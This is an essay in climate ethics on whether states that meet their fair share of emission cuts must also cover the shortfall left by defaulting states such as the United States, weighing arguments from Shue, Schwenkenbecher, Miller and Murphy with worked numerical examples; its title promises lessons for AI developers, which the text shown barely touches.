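# Whether willing states must cover the emission cuts that other states fail to make, and what follows for AI developers

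## Fair shares of emission cuts and the gap left when states fall short

Limiting climate change requires emission cuts from many states, and some cut less than they should. Climate ethicists have long disagreed about what the other states then owe. A willing state might be allowed to cut less than its original share, might still owe exactly that share, or might have to cut more to make up the shortfall. The philosopher David Miller holds that justice requires no more than a state's own share, while Henry Shue argues that willing states may have to do more. The same question arises in other shared efforts, including the effort to make artificial intelligence safe, where a careful developer may have careless rivals.

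The United States is currently the clearest case of a state falling short. It left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, in January 2026 and has abandoned the emissions pledge it made in 2024, as Harlan (2026) reported in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*. American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the combined increase among countries whose emissions rose, according to the United Nations figures in Borenstein (2026), *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate*. Emissions fell in 63 other countries, including most of Europe. If the United States owed a large cut regardless of the treaty and is not going to make it, do France and Germany now owe more? The shortfall also extends beyond the United States. The pledges now in force would lower global emissions by 11–15% by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's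 *UNEP* (2026), compared with 45% on the path that overshoots 1.5°C of warming the least.

### Why a cut counts the same anywhere

Mitigation means reducing greenhouse gas emissions or removing such gases from the air. Most philosophers who write about duties to mitigate mean reducing emissions, as Bourban notes in *Mitigation Duties*. For now, nearly all mitigation also comes from reducing emissions. A year of carbon removal, excluding conventional methods such as planting forests, offsets less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

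Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to spread it around the globe, so a tonne emitted in Ohio warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne emitted in Dhaka. When the UN Environment Programme was finishing its 2025 emissions report, the American government asked it to remove the data on the United States. The programme's head, Inger Andersen, said that was impossible because "it's one planet", according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

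Cuts are interchangeable for the same reason. A state can make its cuts at home or pay for them abroad, and a tonne that Germany cuts can replace a tonne that the United States does not. Many shared efforts don't work this way. If one farmer leaves a hole in the dyke, the neighbours can't keep anyone dry by building their own stretches higher. If extra cuts in one place couldn't make up for missing cuts in another, there would be little point in asking whether any state has to make them.

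The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. The Global Carbon Project estimates the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes and expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so at the present rate the budget will last less than four years. The size of the budget depends on the limit chosen and on how much risk people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* cites older estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, in which a budget of 420 billion tonnes gave a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C and a budget twice that size gave a one-in-three chance. Once the limit and the level of risk are set, the budget is fixed, and it covers emissions from every human source. If one state then emits a tonne more than its share, the world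 will exceed the budget unless another state emits a tonne less.

### Who owes how much

A budget sets a total but does not specify how to divide it. A state's fair share is the part of the common burden that it would owe if every other state did its part. Climate ethicists have mostly settled on three principles for working out that share, which Mittiga (2019) sets out in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*.

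Under the polluter pays principle, those who caused climate change bear the costs in proportion to their contribution. Many people find this the most natural of the three principles, and it has a long history in international environmental law. Its difficulties are that many past emitters are dead, many could not have known about the harm, and some very poor people have to emit to live decently.

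Under the ability to pay principle, the wealthy bear the costs in proportion to their wealth. This spares the poor, but it means that who pays no longer depends on who caused the problem.

Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who have gained from the activities that cause climate change pay to the extent that they have gained. The principle applies to people alive today who live comfortably because of factories that closed a century ago. It also applies to people who gained a little and are still poor, and many regard this as a defect.

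All three principles are about costs, and the state that bears the cost of a cut need not be the one that makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a developing country that switches to clean technology while richer countries pay for it. So a fair share is best understood as a share of the cost, which a state can bear by closing its own coal plants or by paying for another state to close its plants.

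Some writers combine the principles. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, examines a "hybrid view" that joins polluter pays to ability to pay, and objects that it requires very little of the poor even where they created the costs. Others have thought that the choice of principle hardly matters in practice. Shue argued in 1999 that contribution to the problem, ability to pay and the guarantee of a decent minimum all imply that the wealthy industrial states should pay first. But by Mittiga's count, six of the ten largest emitters in 2012 were developing states, and so were five of the ten with the largest total emissions since 1990. If only recent pollution matters, polluter pays and ability to pay no longer pick out the same states.

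Governments use disagreement about fair shares to defend their own positions. The UN climate convention of 1992 commits them to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase vague enough to support almost any position. India has defended modest targets by pointing to its low emissions per person and its need to develop. The US Senate cited fairness when it refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, and so did President Trump in 2017 when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The political theorist Simon Caney observes in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (2016) that the Paris Agreement assigns no shares and leaves each party to set its own pledge.

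Whichever principle is used to divide the cuts, the shares must add up to the total that the target requires. If states' actual cuts add up to less, at least one state has done less than its share. Which states fall short depends on the principle, and a government can meet its share under one and miss it under another. Brandstedt (2017), in *Non-Ideal Climate Justice*, grants that agents today fall short on most theories of justice, but points out that, on an approach like Caney's, choosing the right response requires a more definite theory of what each agent owed.

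### What follows when some states default

Non-compliance is an agent's failure to do its fair share, so a state that does half its share is non-compliant, as is a state that does nothing. Compliance is full when every agent does its fair share and partial when only some do. A willing state is one prepared to do at least its fair share whatever others do.

The distinction between full and partial compliance comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who built a theory of justice in two stages. Ideal theory sets out what justice requires if everyone complies, and non-ideal theory deals with a world in which some do not. Clements and Formosa (2021) write in *Beyond Ideal Theory* that the first stage sets the goal and the second maps the way there. Writers on climate also use "non-ideal" more loosely, for theories that start from what is politically realistic or that focus on the transition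 away from fossil fuels. Brandstedt thinks the compliance sense is probably the most common in climate ethics, and it is the one that matters for a willing state when others are unwilling. The three burden-sharing principles belong to ideal theory because they fix what each state owes when all the others do their share. They do not yet settle what France, for example, should do when the United States falls short.

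Caney shows why someone must lose out at this second stage. An ideal theory of climate justice assigns duties so that the people threatened by climate change get the protection they are entitled to. It assigns no more work in total than that protection requires, and it divides the work fairly. If some duty-bearers default, the duties that the others discharge no longer add up to full protection. Either the victims then get less than they are entitled to, or someone does more than a fair share, or both happen because the willing cover only part of the missing work. The remaining question, in Caney's words, is "Where should the shortfall lie?"

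He presents this as a point of logic, which it is, provided that the work assigned under the theory is no more than protection requires. If the shares had included a safety margin, a state or two could have dropped out without hurting anyone. Actual climate targets could in principle contain such a margin, but pledges would deliver at most a third of the cut needed by 2035, so the margin would have to be enormous to make a difference.

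Willing states could escape the choice by pressing the others to comply, which is one of the six responses that Caney lists. But until that pressure succeeds and eliminates the shortfall, they still have to choose.

### Ten states and 100 units

In a simple example, ten states, equal in size, wealth and past emissions, must together cut 100 units. Because they are equal, all three principles give each state a fair share of 10 units. Four of them cut nothing. If the other six cut their fair shares, the total is 60 units, which is 40 short of the target.

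Each of the six states has three options. It can cut less than 10 units, arguing that the other four's failure has weakened its own duty. It can cut exactly 10 and treat the missing 40 units as the responsibility of the states that failed to cut them. Or it can cut more than its fair share of 10 to make up for the others' non-compliance, which philosophers call taking up the slack. Caney compares this to a teacher who marks a colleague's exam scripts as well as her own because the colleague has not done them. To close the gap completely, the six must cut 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7 units each.

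| Each willing state cuts | Total cut | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 12 | 72 | 28 |
| 16.7 | 100 | 0 |

States can take up part of the slack. Each bit of warming adds harm, so six states that stop at 12 units each still help the victims somewhat, even though 28 units of cuts are missing.

How much each willing state must cut to close the gap completely depends heavily on how many states default. If *k* of the ten do nothing, each of the others must cut 100 ÷ (10 − *k*) units. One defaulter raises the figure from 10 to 11.1, which a willing state might hardly notice. Five defaulters double it to 20. With eight, the remaining two states must cut 50 units each, so a principle that looked like ordinary decency with one defaulter becomes much more demanding.

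The example treats every unit of cuts as equally costly, but a state normally makes its cheapest cuts first, so going from 10 to 16.7 units would raise its costs by more than two thirds. The example also assumes that the four defaulting states stay at zero whatever the other six do, and that a cut in one state does not push emissions up in another. Whether these two assumptions hold is a question of fact, and the answer could change how much the willing states achieve.

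If fair shares depend on wealth, the size of the gap also depends on which states default. Suppose that five of the ten states are rich and five are poor, that each rich state has three times the wealth of a poor one, and that ability to pay is the right principle. The fair shares are then 15 units for each rich state and 5 for each poor one, which still add up to 100. The gap is 60 units if the four defaulters are all rich, 20 if they are all poor, and 40 again if two are rich and two are poor. In that last case, three rich states and three poor ones remain willing.

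Those six could divide the missing 40 units equally, at 6.7 each. A rich state would then go from 15 to 21.7, while a poor one would go from 5 to 11.7, more than double its fair share. If they divided the 40 in proportion to wealth, each rich state would cut 25 in total and each poor one 8.3. According to Brandstedt, most climate ethicists favour a division like this, in which the extra cuts go to those able to make them, after setting aside what people need for a good life. Caney makes the same point about individuals. He finds it implausible to tell a Bangladeshi villager to cut her emissions further because others have not cut theirs, though it might be right to tell a wealthy American to do so. If the three poor states cannot cut more than their original 5, each of the three rich ones would have to cut 28.3 to close the gap, nearly twice its fair share.

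## Whether other states' failure lowers or raises a willing state's duty

In the years before the Paris Agreement, Australia promised to cut its emissions to 5% below their 2000 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It would go up to 15% if the major developing economies agreed to restrain their emissions and rich countries took on targets like its own, and to 25% if the world reached an ambitious global deal. The European Union, Japan, New Zealand and Norway made similar offers. The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Bridging The Emissions Gap* (2013), thinks the unconditional 5% fell far short of Australia's fair share. If she is right, Australia was withholding cuts it already owed, not just extra ones, until other countries did their part.

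The moral philosopher Henry Shue drew this distinction in a 2011 essay, *Face Reality? After You!*, which Schwenkenbecher quotes. He wrote that governments defend their bargaining positions as a refusal to do more than their fair share until others have done theirs. But the United States and a number of other countries were refusing to do even their fair share until then, which Shue thought was "an entirely different matter". In the example of ten equal states that each owe 10 units of cuts, four of which cut nothing, a willing state that stops at 10 declines to take up the slack, while one that stops at 3 and cites the four as its reason also defaults and widens the gap by 7 units.

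Shue compares states in this position to rescuers who come upon bleeding victims. In a simple version, two passers-by find two people bleeding at the roadside, and each passer-by can bandage one of them. If one passer-by leaves, the other may reasonably wonder whether she has to treat both victims, but she clearly may not leave both to bleed, because the victim in front of her needs a bandage just as badly as before. The minimum duty is therefore to do one's own fair share, whatever others do.

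In the 2011 essay, Shue also calls for leadership. If every government waits for the others to act, none will, and an appeal to justice leads to inaction. He concludes that wealthy states should do the equivalent of their fair share even if other states do not. Leadership in this sense is modest, since the state that goes first gives up only what it already owed, and it owes this whether or not others follow.

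### Why a state owes its share before others pay theirs

The minimum duty looks obvious in the case of the bleeding victims, but the passers-by didn't cause the accident, whereas states did cause climate change. In *After You*, Shue (1994) had already argued from that fact.

The air can take up only so much greenhouse gas before the planet warms. Nobody can raise that limit, so whatever one country uses is unavailable to others. A country that emits more than its fair share is therefore taking from the shares of others, including very poor people who will have to emit more to escape poverty. Shue counts this as a wrong even if no treaty has ever allotted the shares. People judge treaties to be fair or unfair, and they couldn't do that if fairness began with treaties. A country that is wronging others should stop at its own expense, whether or not anyone else stops.

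Shue argues that we can tell when a government is far from its fair share, even if it objects that nobody can say what that share is. He compares this to tennis, where people can argue about a ball that lands near the line but not about one that lands among the spectators. In the 1993 figures he used, the industrialised countries had 15.7% of the world's people and produced 48.5% of its carbon emissions. They emitted 11.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, against 1.1 tonnes in the developing countries.

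The reply works well against the rich countries of 1994 but less well against a state whose emissions are close to its fair share. Many large emitters are developing states, and whether one of them has exceeded its share can depend on which burden-sharing principle is correct. Such a state still has a minimum duty, but it can dispute in good faith how large that duty is.

In later work Shue made an argument that hardly relies on shares. A state that is damaging other people ought to stop as promptly as it can, and its share of that task is whatever it takes to end its own contribution. Questions of fair division mostly come up when people have to help with a problem they did not cause. On this view, a government can't excuse delay on the grounds that negotiators haven't agreed on who owes what. But no state can end its emissions overnight, and Shue allows for strong reasons to go more slowly,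 so the argument shows that a state must start now without setting a figure for 2035. It also gives a state no reason to do more once it has ended its own contribution.

### When holding back could be right

Shue says that a state is "normally" bound to do its share even when others fail to do theirs. The exception he has in mind is a joint project that is useless unless it is finished, such as an arch, which falls down if stones are missing, so there is no point in adding one more. He thinks that controlling global warming is more like building a wall. A wall that ends up lower than planned may still do some good, so each builder should add the stone she promised even after others have broken their promises.

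Schwenkenbecher's equivalent of the arch is a heavy armoire that takes four people to lift. If only three turn up, they have no reason to lift their corners. If the armoire is crushing somebody, they must still do something for him other than lifting. She thinks emissions are different because every cut contributes something. She grants that if nothing willing countries did could have a significant effect, it might be right for them to spend their money only on adapting to a warmer climate.

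But the climate does have thresholds, and Schwenkenbecher relies on them when she warns of irreversible effects beyond 2°C of warming. A tipping point is a level of warming past which some change, such as the melting of an ice sheet, continues by itself. If everyone knew that a tipping point lay at exactly 2°C, and that the world would reach 2.5°C whatever the willing states did, their cuts could not prevent that change, just as three people cannot move the armoire.

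But nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are. Suppose that one lies somewhere between 100 and 200 units of further emissions, with every level equally likely, and that the world is heading for 160 units. The chance of crossing it is 60%. A state that cuts 5 extra units lowers that chance to 55%, even though its cut will probably make no difference to whether this tipping point is crossed. There are also several tipping points at different unknown levels, and each bit of warming does harm anyway, so emissions behave much more like the wall than the arch.

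Schwenkenbecher also makes a case for holding back as a sanction. A state that withdraws its contribution lowers cooperation for a while, but may raise it later by showing defectors that they will gain nothing. She thinks this can work if the state makes clear that it is punishing others rather than simply defecting, the others believe the threat, and they value the common good more than the savings from shirking.

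She doubts that emissions meet these conditions. If a capable state refuses to cut, the others will likely go on failing, and some may take the refusal as a reason to defect too, since nobody likes being exploited. Several states had also made their larger pledges depend on what others pledged, so a state that held back would prevent those cuts as well as its own. Holding back would also harm states that aren't at fault. If Germany withholds a cut to punish the United States, the extra warming reaches Bangladesh too, which has done nothing to deserve it.

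A sanction also takes time to work. Suppose that a state withholds its yearly cut of 10 units for one year, and that with probability *p* this persuades one defaulter to cut 10 units in every later year. The sanction adds 10 units of emissions. Over ten later years, it prevents 100 units if it succeeds, so it reduces total emissions on average when *p* is above 10%. With three later years, *p* has to be above a third, and with only one, even certain success would only offset the 10 units added. The carbon budget for 1.5°C has less than four years left, so a sanction that started today would need better than a one-in-three chance of success to reduce total emissions in that time, even if no other state copied the withdrawal. The present American government seems unlikely to change its policy because Germany started to emit more.

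For Schwenkenbecher, whether to use the sanction depends on whether it would work. Shue's 1994 argument seems to rule it out even if it would work. He writes that a country ought not to use a refusal to cut its excess emissions as leverage in bargaining, because a threat to go on doing wrong is "simple bullying". His objection covers only the cuts that a state already owes. Germany could still offer to raise its cut from 10 units to 14 if China did the same, and this would not be a threat to do wrong unless Germany already owed the 14.

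### Schwenkenbecher's case for doing more

Schwenkenbecher thinks that states in Germany's position do owe something extra. She writes about the emissions gap, which is the difference between the emissions that pledges or policies would produce and the level that a temperature goal allows. In 2012 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the gap for 2°C would be 8 to 13 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2020, in carbon dioxide equivalent. Her argument for taking up the slack has five premises.

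1. A capable state can cut its emissions by more than its fair share, or help other states to cut theirs.
2. Each extra cut reduces the harm, whatever the defaulting states do.
3. The harm would be an injustice to its victims.
4. The harm is irreversible, so the defaulters can't repair it by complying later.
5. The extra cost is bearable, and the unfairness to the willing state is no greater than the unfairness to the victims.

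She concludes that capable states ought to make some of the cuts that others fail to make, within the limits of their capacity. She thinks hardly anyone would dispute this where the extra burden is small and the gain is large, and that the argument would then hardly need to mention injustice or irreversibility. But closing the emissions gap is costly, and no single state can be sure of achieving it, so she adds the third and fourth premises to compensate for these difficulties.

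By capable states, Schwenkenbecher means those with a lot of emissions to cut and the wealth and technology to cut them. She says they could close the gap together, but the willing ones among them might not be able to close it without the rest. In the example of ten states, eight defaulters leave the other two with 50 units each to cut, and a state that emits only 30 units can't cut 50 at home. It could pay for cuts elsewhere, which Schwenkenbecher also counts as taking up the slack, but only as much as it can afford. She allows for these limits in her conclusion by asking willing states to take up only some of the slack.

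The second premise mostly holds once tipping points are set aside. Schwenkenbecher adds that a state's cuts can also work indirectly, by making clean technology cheaper, bringing other states' conditional pledges into effect, and showing voters elsewhere that a low-emission life is possible. How much these effects add, and whether emissions abroad rise in response to cuts at home, are empirical questions.

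### Whose injustice it is

The third premise rests on the fact that the worst of climate change will fall on people who did least to cause it, many of them poor and many not yet born. Including the unborn raises the non-identity problem, a puzzle Derek Parfit made famous. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive under weak cuts are different people from those who would have lived under strong cuts. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that weak cuts made them worse off, since they wouldn't otherwise exist.

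Schwenkenbecher leaves the puzzle to others and quotes Shue's view that people have responsibilities to future human beings "whatever their numbers and identities". This is more a position than a solution. But the puzzle casts as much doubt on a state's duty to cut its original 10 units as on a duty to cut any extra ones, so anyone who accepts the minimum duty to future people has already set it aside.

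On Shue's 1994 account, a country wrongs others when it emits more than its fair share. A state that has cut its 10 units therefore wrongs no one, and the defaulters are responsible for the missing 40. Schwenkenbecher argues that the duty to mitigate is a duty not to harm, which many people regard as stricter than a duty to help. This claim seems right for the first 10 units but doubtful for the eleventh, because a state that stays within its share and refuses to cut further is failing to prevent a harm that other states cause. One could answer that, since the defaulters have used up the emissions budget, even emissions within the willing state's fair share now do damage. The extra cuts would then fall under the duty not to harm, but only if one gave up Shue's test, on which emissions become wrong when they exceed a fair share.

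The difference matters because David Miller accepts that complying states have an obligation to take up the slack on climate change, but calls it a "humanitarian obligation", as Schwenkenbecher reports in a note. He also agrees that injustice and irreversibility both bear on what those states should do. A humanitarian obligation gives a state good reason to do more, but nobody may force it to. Although nobody is in a position to force France to cut 16.7 units, the distinction makes some practical difference. If France stopped at 10, other states could urge it to go on, but on Miller's view they would have no right to penalise it. Schwenkenbecher's five premises don't settle whether they would have that right, so someone could accept all five and still agree with Miller about what kind of duty it is.

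### Defaults that cannot be repaired

If a default is reversible, a complying state can either do the missing work or get the defaulter to do it. If it is irreversible, the complying state can only choose whether to do the missing work. Schwenkenbecher takes this observation from Miller and specifies what is irreversible. A government can reverse its decision not to cut emissions, but it can't reverse the warming that its delay has already caused. Later spending on sea walls and storm shelters only helps people cope with that warming.

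She wrote in her paper that unless states made deeper cuts before 2020, they would probably miss the chance to hold warming to 2°C. She called this a type of emergency, and suggested that fairness may count for less in an emergency than in a long-term arrangement. 2020 has passed and there is still a gap. Further warming is no more reversible than it was, so the fourth premise still holds. But an emergency that has gone on since 2013 is starting to look like a long-term arrangement, and states that take up the slack on the understanding that it is temporary may fairly ask when it will end.

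Irreversibility matters most where states can prevent a particular disaster now and can't prevent it later. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, asks what people should do when they suspect that they are in this position but can't be sure. He restates three conditions from an earlier paper and holds that, when all three are met, people ought to act promptly and vigorously:

- **Massive loss.** The possible losses are enormous.
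- **Threshold likelihood.** Nobody can put a number on the probability, but scientists understand the mechanism well, and they can see the conditions for it building up.
- **Non-excessive cost.** Prevention doesn't cost too much.

The middle condition takes the place of a probability estimate. Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", because without it any imaginable catastrophe would call for urgent action. Once it is met, he thinks people should ignore the odds, because an unknown probability isn't necessarily small. When the loss is this large, the only acceptable probability is as close to zero as people can get it without inordinate cost.

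Shue's example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the UN's climate science body did not consider its collapse likely in this century. In 2014 glaciologists published evidence that the collapse was already under way and could no longer be stopped, though it would probably take 200 to 300 years. Most of the damage was still far off, but the chance to prevent it had passed before most people knew they had one. Shue calls the last moment when a disaster can be prevented the "time-of-last-opportunity", and it can come decades or centuries before the disaster itself. Findings since 2014 could change the date or reopen the question for some of the ice, but a last opportunity could still pass unnoticed in this way.

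One of the 2014 studies suggested that the ice might have begun to thin several decades earlier, perhaps around the Second World War. Shue says he was tempted to excuse everyone who missed the chance, until Caney pointed out that he was not holding people in the past to the standard he recommends for the present. He now holds earlier politicians responsible to the extent that they took too few precautions. His own conditions limit how far back that responsibility can go, since they require a well-understood mechanism. The specific warning he cites about West Antarctica, by the glaciologist John Mercer, dates from 1978.

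If the West Antarctic ice is already lost, no state has a reason to cut emissions to save it. Shue is concerned about what may come next. The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by 7 metres, and the East Antarctic sheet holds enough to raise it by about 50. Melting Arctic ice could disrupt the Atlantic current that warms Western Europe, and thawing permafrost in Siberia could release a surge of methane.

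Scientists don't know all the combinations of conditions that could set off each of these disasters. Shue thinks they don't need to. If one condition appears in every combination, removing it prevents the disaster. On the available evidence, the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air appears in every combination for all of them.

This is good advice for humanity, which could stop the build-up of carbon dioxide. A willing state can only slow the build-up and lower the odds, as in the example of the 5 units, because the gas will keep accumulating for as long as the defaulters emit it. Shue's reasoning still counts in favour of the state's extra cuts, but it doesn't guarantee that they will prevent any particular harm.

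He ends with a wager about whether this is the last opportunity to prevent some further disaster. If it is not, states that cut emissions fast will have done more for later generations than they had to, which he calls "a good kind of mistake to make". If it is and states do nothing, they will have let an avoidable disaster become unavoidable. Waiting also makes the job bigger. In *The World Needs Many New Climate Activists Right Now* (2023), he explained to Current Affairs that melting Arctic ice uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than the ice did, and the warmer water then melts more ice.

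A later generation may not be able to undo the damage by taking carbon dioxide back out of the air. *Who has a moral responsibility to slow climate change?*, a review by the philosopher Säde Hormio, reports Shue's argument for this from his 2021 book *The Pivotal Generation*. Shue warns that "Temporary changes can produce permanent effects". Even if somebody builds carbon removal on the necessary scale, the climate may pass a tipping point before the removal takes effect.

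### What the extra would cost

Both Shue's wager and Schwenkenbecher's fifth premise depend on the burden of cutting emissions being bearable. Shue accepts that everyone has some basic rights, which limit what can be demanded of them, whatever is at stake for others. For example, nobody has to keep saving drowning children until she drowns too. He doesn't try to say where the limit lies in general, because he thinks cutting emissions is nowhere near it. As evidence, he cites a 2015 report by the bank Citigroup, which compared the extra cost of a low-carbon path with world output and found it affordable. Schwenkenbecher uses the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 estimates, which put the cost of action at about 1% of world output a year and the cost of inaction at 5% to 20%.

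These figures assume that the whole world shares the work. Suppose instead that the willing states pay for everything, and that Stern's 1% is right. If they produce half of the world's output, it costs them 2% of theirs. If they produce a third, it costs them 3%, and if they produce a tenth, 10%. The true figures would be higher, because the cheapest cuts come first. A coalition of large economies could probably pay for all the cuts without great hardship, while a few mid-sized ones could not. The evidence that Shue and Schwenkenbecher give thus supports a duty to do more, but how much more depends on the willing states' combined share of the world's output.

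Schwenkenbecher gives a cost for one country. A plan to move Australia's power stations and other fixed energy supply to zero carbon would cost the equivalent of 3% of the country's output for ten years. She admits that fast cuts can raise energy prices, make exports less competitive and eliminate jobs, but she also counts the benefits of cleaner air, less dependence on oil and gas, and new technology to sell abroad. She points out that every state has to bring its emissions close to zero eventually, so a state that takes up the slack is mainly doing early what it would have had to do later. The extra burden is therefore smaller than it looks, though a state that closes a coal plant ten years early still loses ten years of use from it.

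She claims that the injustice to victims probably exceeds the cost to most countries, but not that every state can bear that cost. Each case, she says, depends on how much the country is able to cut. A government that rejects her conclusion would do best to challenge her premise about cost, and it would have to show its accounts as evidence.

### How far Shue goes

In 1994 Shue held that a state is normally bound to do its own share even when others fail to do theirs. In 2011 he condemned states that refuse to do even their share, but left open whether a state that has done its share may refuse to do more. *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* takes a firmer position, using the example of a rescue. Suppose you and I come upon two drowning children. Each of us could rescue one, but you leave. Shue says I ought to save both, as long as I can do so safely.

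Shue takes his reasoning from the philosopher Anja Karnein, who published a general defence of taking up the slack in 2014. My relationship with you is separate from my relationship with the second child. You have treated me unfairly, so I have a complaint against you, but the child has done nothing to me. If I owe a friend $10 and someone else cheated me out of $5 yesterday, I can't repay my friend only $5 to make up for the loss. The child can expect only so much of me, but your walking away doesn't lower that limit. Shue sets it at what is reasonable for me to bear, which may be a good deal more than I would have had to do if you had stayed.

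He applies this to generations, not states. The shirkers in his article are the "grandparents", his own generation, especially the Americans who were in their prime when governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and who then wasted two decades. Today's "parents" therefore have to do more than their share. They may recover some of the cost from the grandparents, and he suggests a surcharge on the grandparents' income tax or a deduction from their state pensions, but they may not pass the bad treatment on to their children.

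Karnein's reasoning applies to states too, because it does not depend on when the shirker and the rescuer live, and the two people at the water's edge are contemporaries. Shue also cites Caney as reaching the same conclusion about climate change in 2005, in an argument about those who comply and those who don't. If France can bear the cost of doing more than its share, its complaint against the United States does not entitle it to let people in Bangladesh suffer from the cuts the United States failed to make.

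Another of Shue's arguments applies between generations but not between states that exist at the same time. In *Tackling Climate Change* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2019), he maintains that a complaint about an unfair burden makes sense only if someone could redistribute the burden. The people of the 1940s had to fight the Nazis by themselves, and it would have been pointless to ask the people of the 1960s to take a turn. He uses the arch again here, as an example of work that one generation can't leave half finished for the next. But present-day states can redistribute their burdens, since the United States could close coal plants this year. France therefore has a complaint that the generation of the 1940s didn't have, and can press the United States to act while deciding how much of the American share to cover.

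*The Pivotal Generation* is also about generations. Hormio describes it as explaining why people now alive, chiefly those in the United States and other affluent countries, must act at once for the sake of later generations. Shue does distinguish between states when he discusses who owes most. He told *Current Affairs* that it would be unfair for the United States and India each to cut 3% a year, because India has emitted far less and is still fairly poor. Those are reasons to give the United States a larger fair share of the cuts, but they don't determine who should make the American cuts if the United States won't.

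Hormio's main criticism is that the "we" in Shue's book covers very different people, from politicians and oil executives who knew the risks to citizens who barely understand them. She wants Shue to separate what each group must do. States' duties need to be separated in the same way. If a whole generation has a duty to stop the build-up of carbon dioxide and half of its governments refuse, the other half still has to work out how much of the missing work falls to, say, France and how much to Germany.

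## Whether it is unfair to require willing states to do more

Suppose that France has cut its 10 units, and that others now want it to cut 16.7 because four states have cut nothing. A French minister could object that France is already worse off than those four states and that further cuts would widen the gap. She could also object that France would be making cuts it would not have had to make if every state had done its share. Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, treat these similar-sounding objections separately. The first fails quickly, but the second is harder to answer.

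### Falling behind the shirkers

David Miller states the first objection on behalf of someone who has done her share and refuses to do more. She says that doing more would put her at "a double disadvantage relative to the non-compliers", because she has done her share while they haven't done theirs, and she would then be doing part of theirs too. Governments take this seriously because their industries compete. If French steelmakers have to pay for clean furnaces and their American rivals don't, the French ones may lose orders.

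Miller doesn't accept the objection, and neither do Hohl and Roser. Schwenkenbecher explains that it would give a state a reason to default whenever others do. France falls 10 units behind the shirkers just by cutting its own 10. If falling behind a shirker excuses a state from making a cut, it excuses France from those 10 units as well as the extra 6.7. The ten states would also be level if none of them cut anything.

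The minister could reply that a disadvantage of 10 units is tolerable and one of 16.7 is not, but would then need a reason to draw the line at 10 rather than at 8 or 14. The obvious reason is that France would have borne 10 units anyway if everyone had complied, which is the second objection.

### Murphy's limit

The second objection compares France's cuts with those it would have made if every state had complied. France would have cut 10 units in that case, so it has a complaint only about the units beyond those 10.

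In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy turns this complaint into a limit on beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being. Utilitarians hold that each person should do as much good as possible. Murphy thinks the main problem with this principle is that it makes unfair demands on people who comply when others don't, whereas critics usually object that it asks too much. He argues that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of an agent when others are expected to do less. On his view, no agent has to sacrifice so much that it ends up worse off than it could expect to be if everyone complied. Within that limit, it must do as much good as it can.

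*Give Till It Hurts?* quotes the intuition behind this objection: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." Murphy has a theory that supports it. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, he sees beneficence as a job shared by everyone in a position to help, with each person owing only a fair part. Without such a limit, how much everyone else must do depends on how many people shirk. In the example of ten states, eight defaulters raise the amount required of each of the other two from 10 units to 50, although those two have done nothing wrong. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a related worry in 1981. If everyone knows that people with "tenderer consciences" will make up any shortfall, those who are tempted to hold back will be more tempted.

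Murphy limits how much each state must sacrifice, so a willing state may have to cut more units than its fair share if the total cost stays the same. Suppose that in each of the ten states the first 5 units of cuts cost €1 billion each and the next 5 cost €3 billion each, so that a fair share costs €20 billion. The four defaulters have left 20 cheap units undone. If they let other states pay for those, each willing state can buy 3.3 cheap units abroad, make its own 5 cheap cuts, and spend the remaining €11.7 billion on 3.9 expensive ones at home. Each then cuts 12.2 units for the same €20 billion, and the six together cut about 73 instead of 60. Murphy would require this of the willing states because he holds that agents must do as much good as they can within the limit, but he wouldn't require them to pay for the remaining 27 units.

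Murphy's wording has the odd result that a willing state can do less than its own share when the other states' default also harms it. Suppose now that every unit costs €1 billion to cut, and that every missing unit does €50 million of damage to each of the ten states. Under full compliance, France loses €10 billion. If four states default and France still cuts 10 units, it loses €12 billion, because the 40 missing units do €2 billion of damage to it. On a literal reading, France could stop at just under 8 units, which would bring its total loss back to €10 billion. Murphy can avoid this result, since he is writing about the duty to help. He thinks that each agent also has an individual duty not to harm others, and if a state's own 10 units fall under that duty, as Shue believes, the limit doesn't apply to them.

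### Where the unfairness comes from

Murphy is reluctant to call it unfair, in the ordinary sense, to require people to make up for what others fail to do. He thinks fairness is normally about treating people alike, and a rule that requires every state to do whatever the victims need, given what other states are doing, treats all ten states alike. It applies to the shirkers as well as to France.

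Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, answers with the example of a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do extra work for a month in return for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden changes his mind and demands a second month of work. When Jake protests, the warden says he treats every prisoner this way. Jake has still been treated unfairly, because the warden broke their agreement, and breaking it with everyone doesn't make that fair. Horton thinks a rule requiring extra work is unfair in a similar way, because the burdens of a common task should fall on everyone who ought to contribute, and this rule puts them only on those who do.

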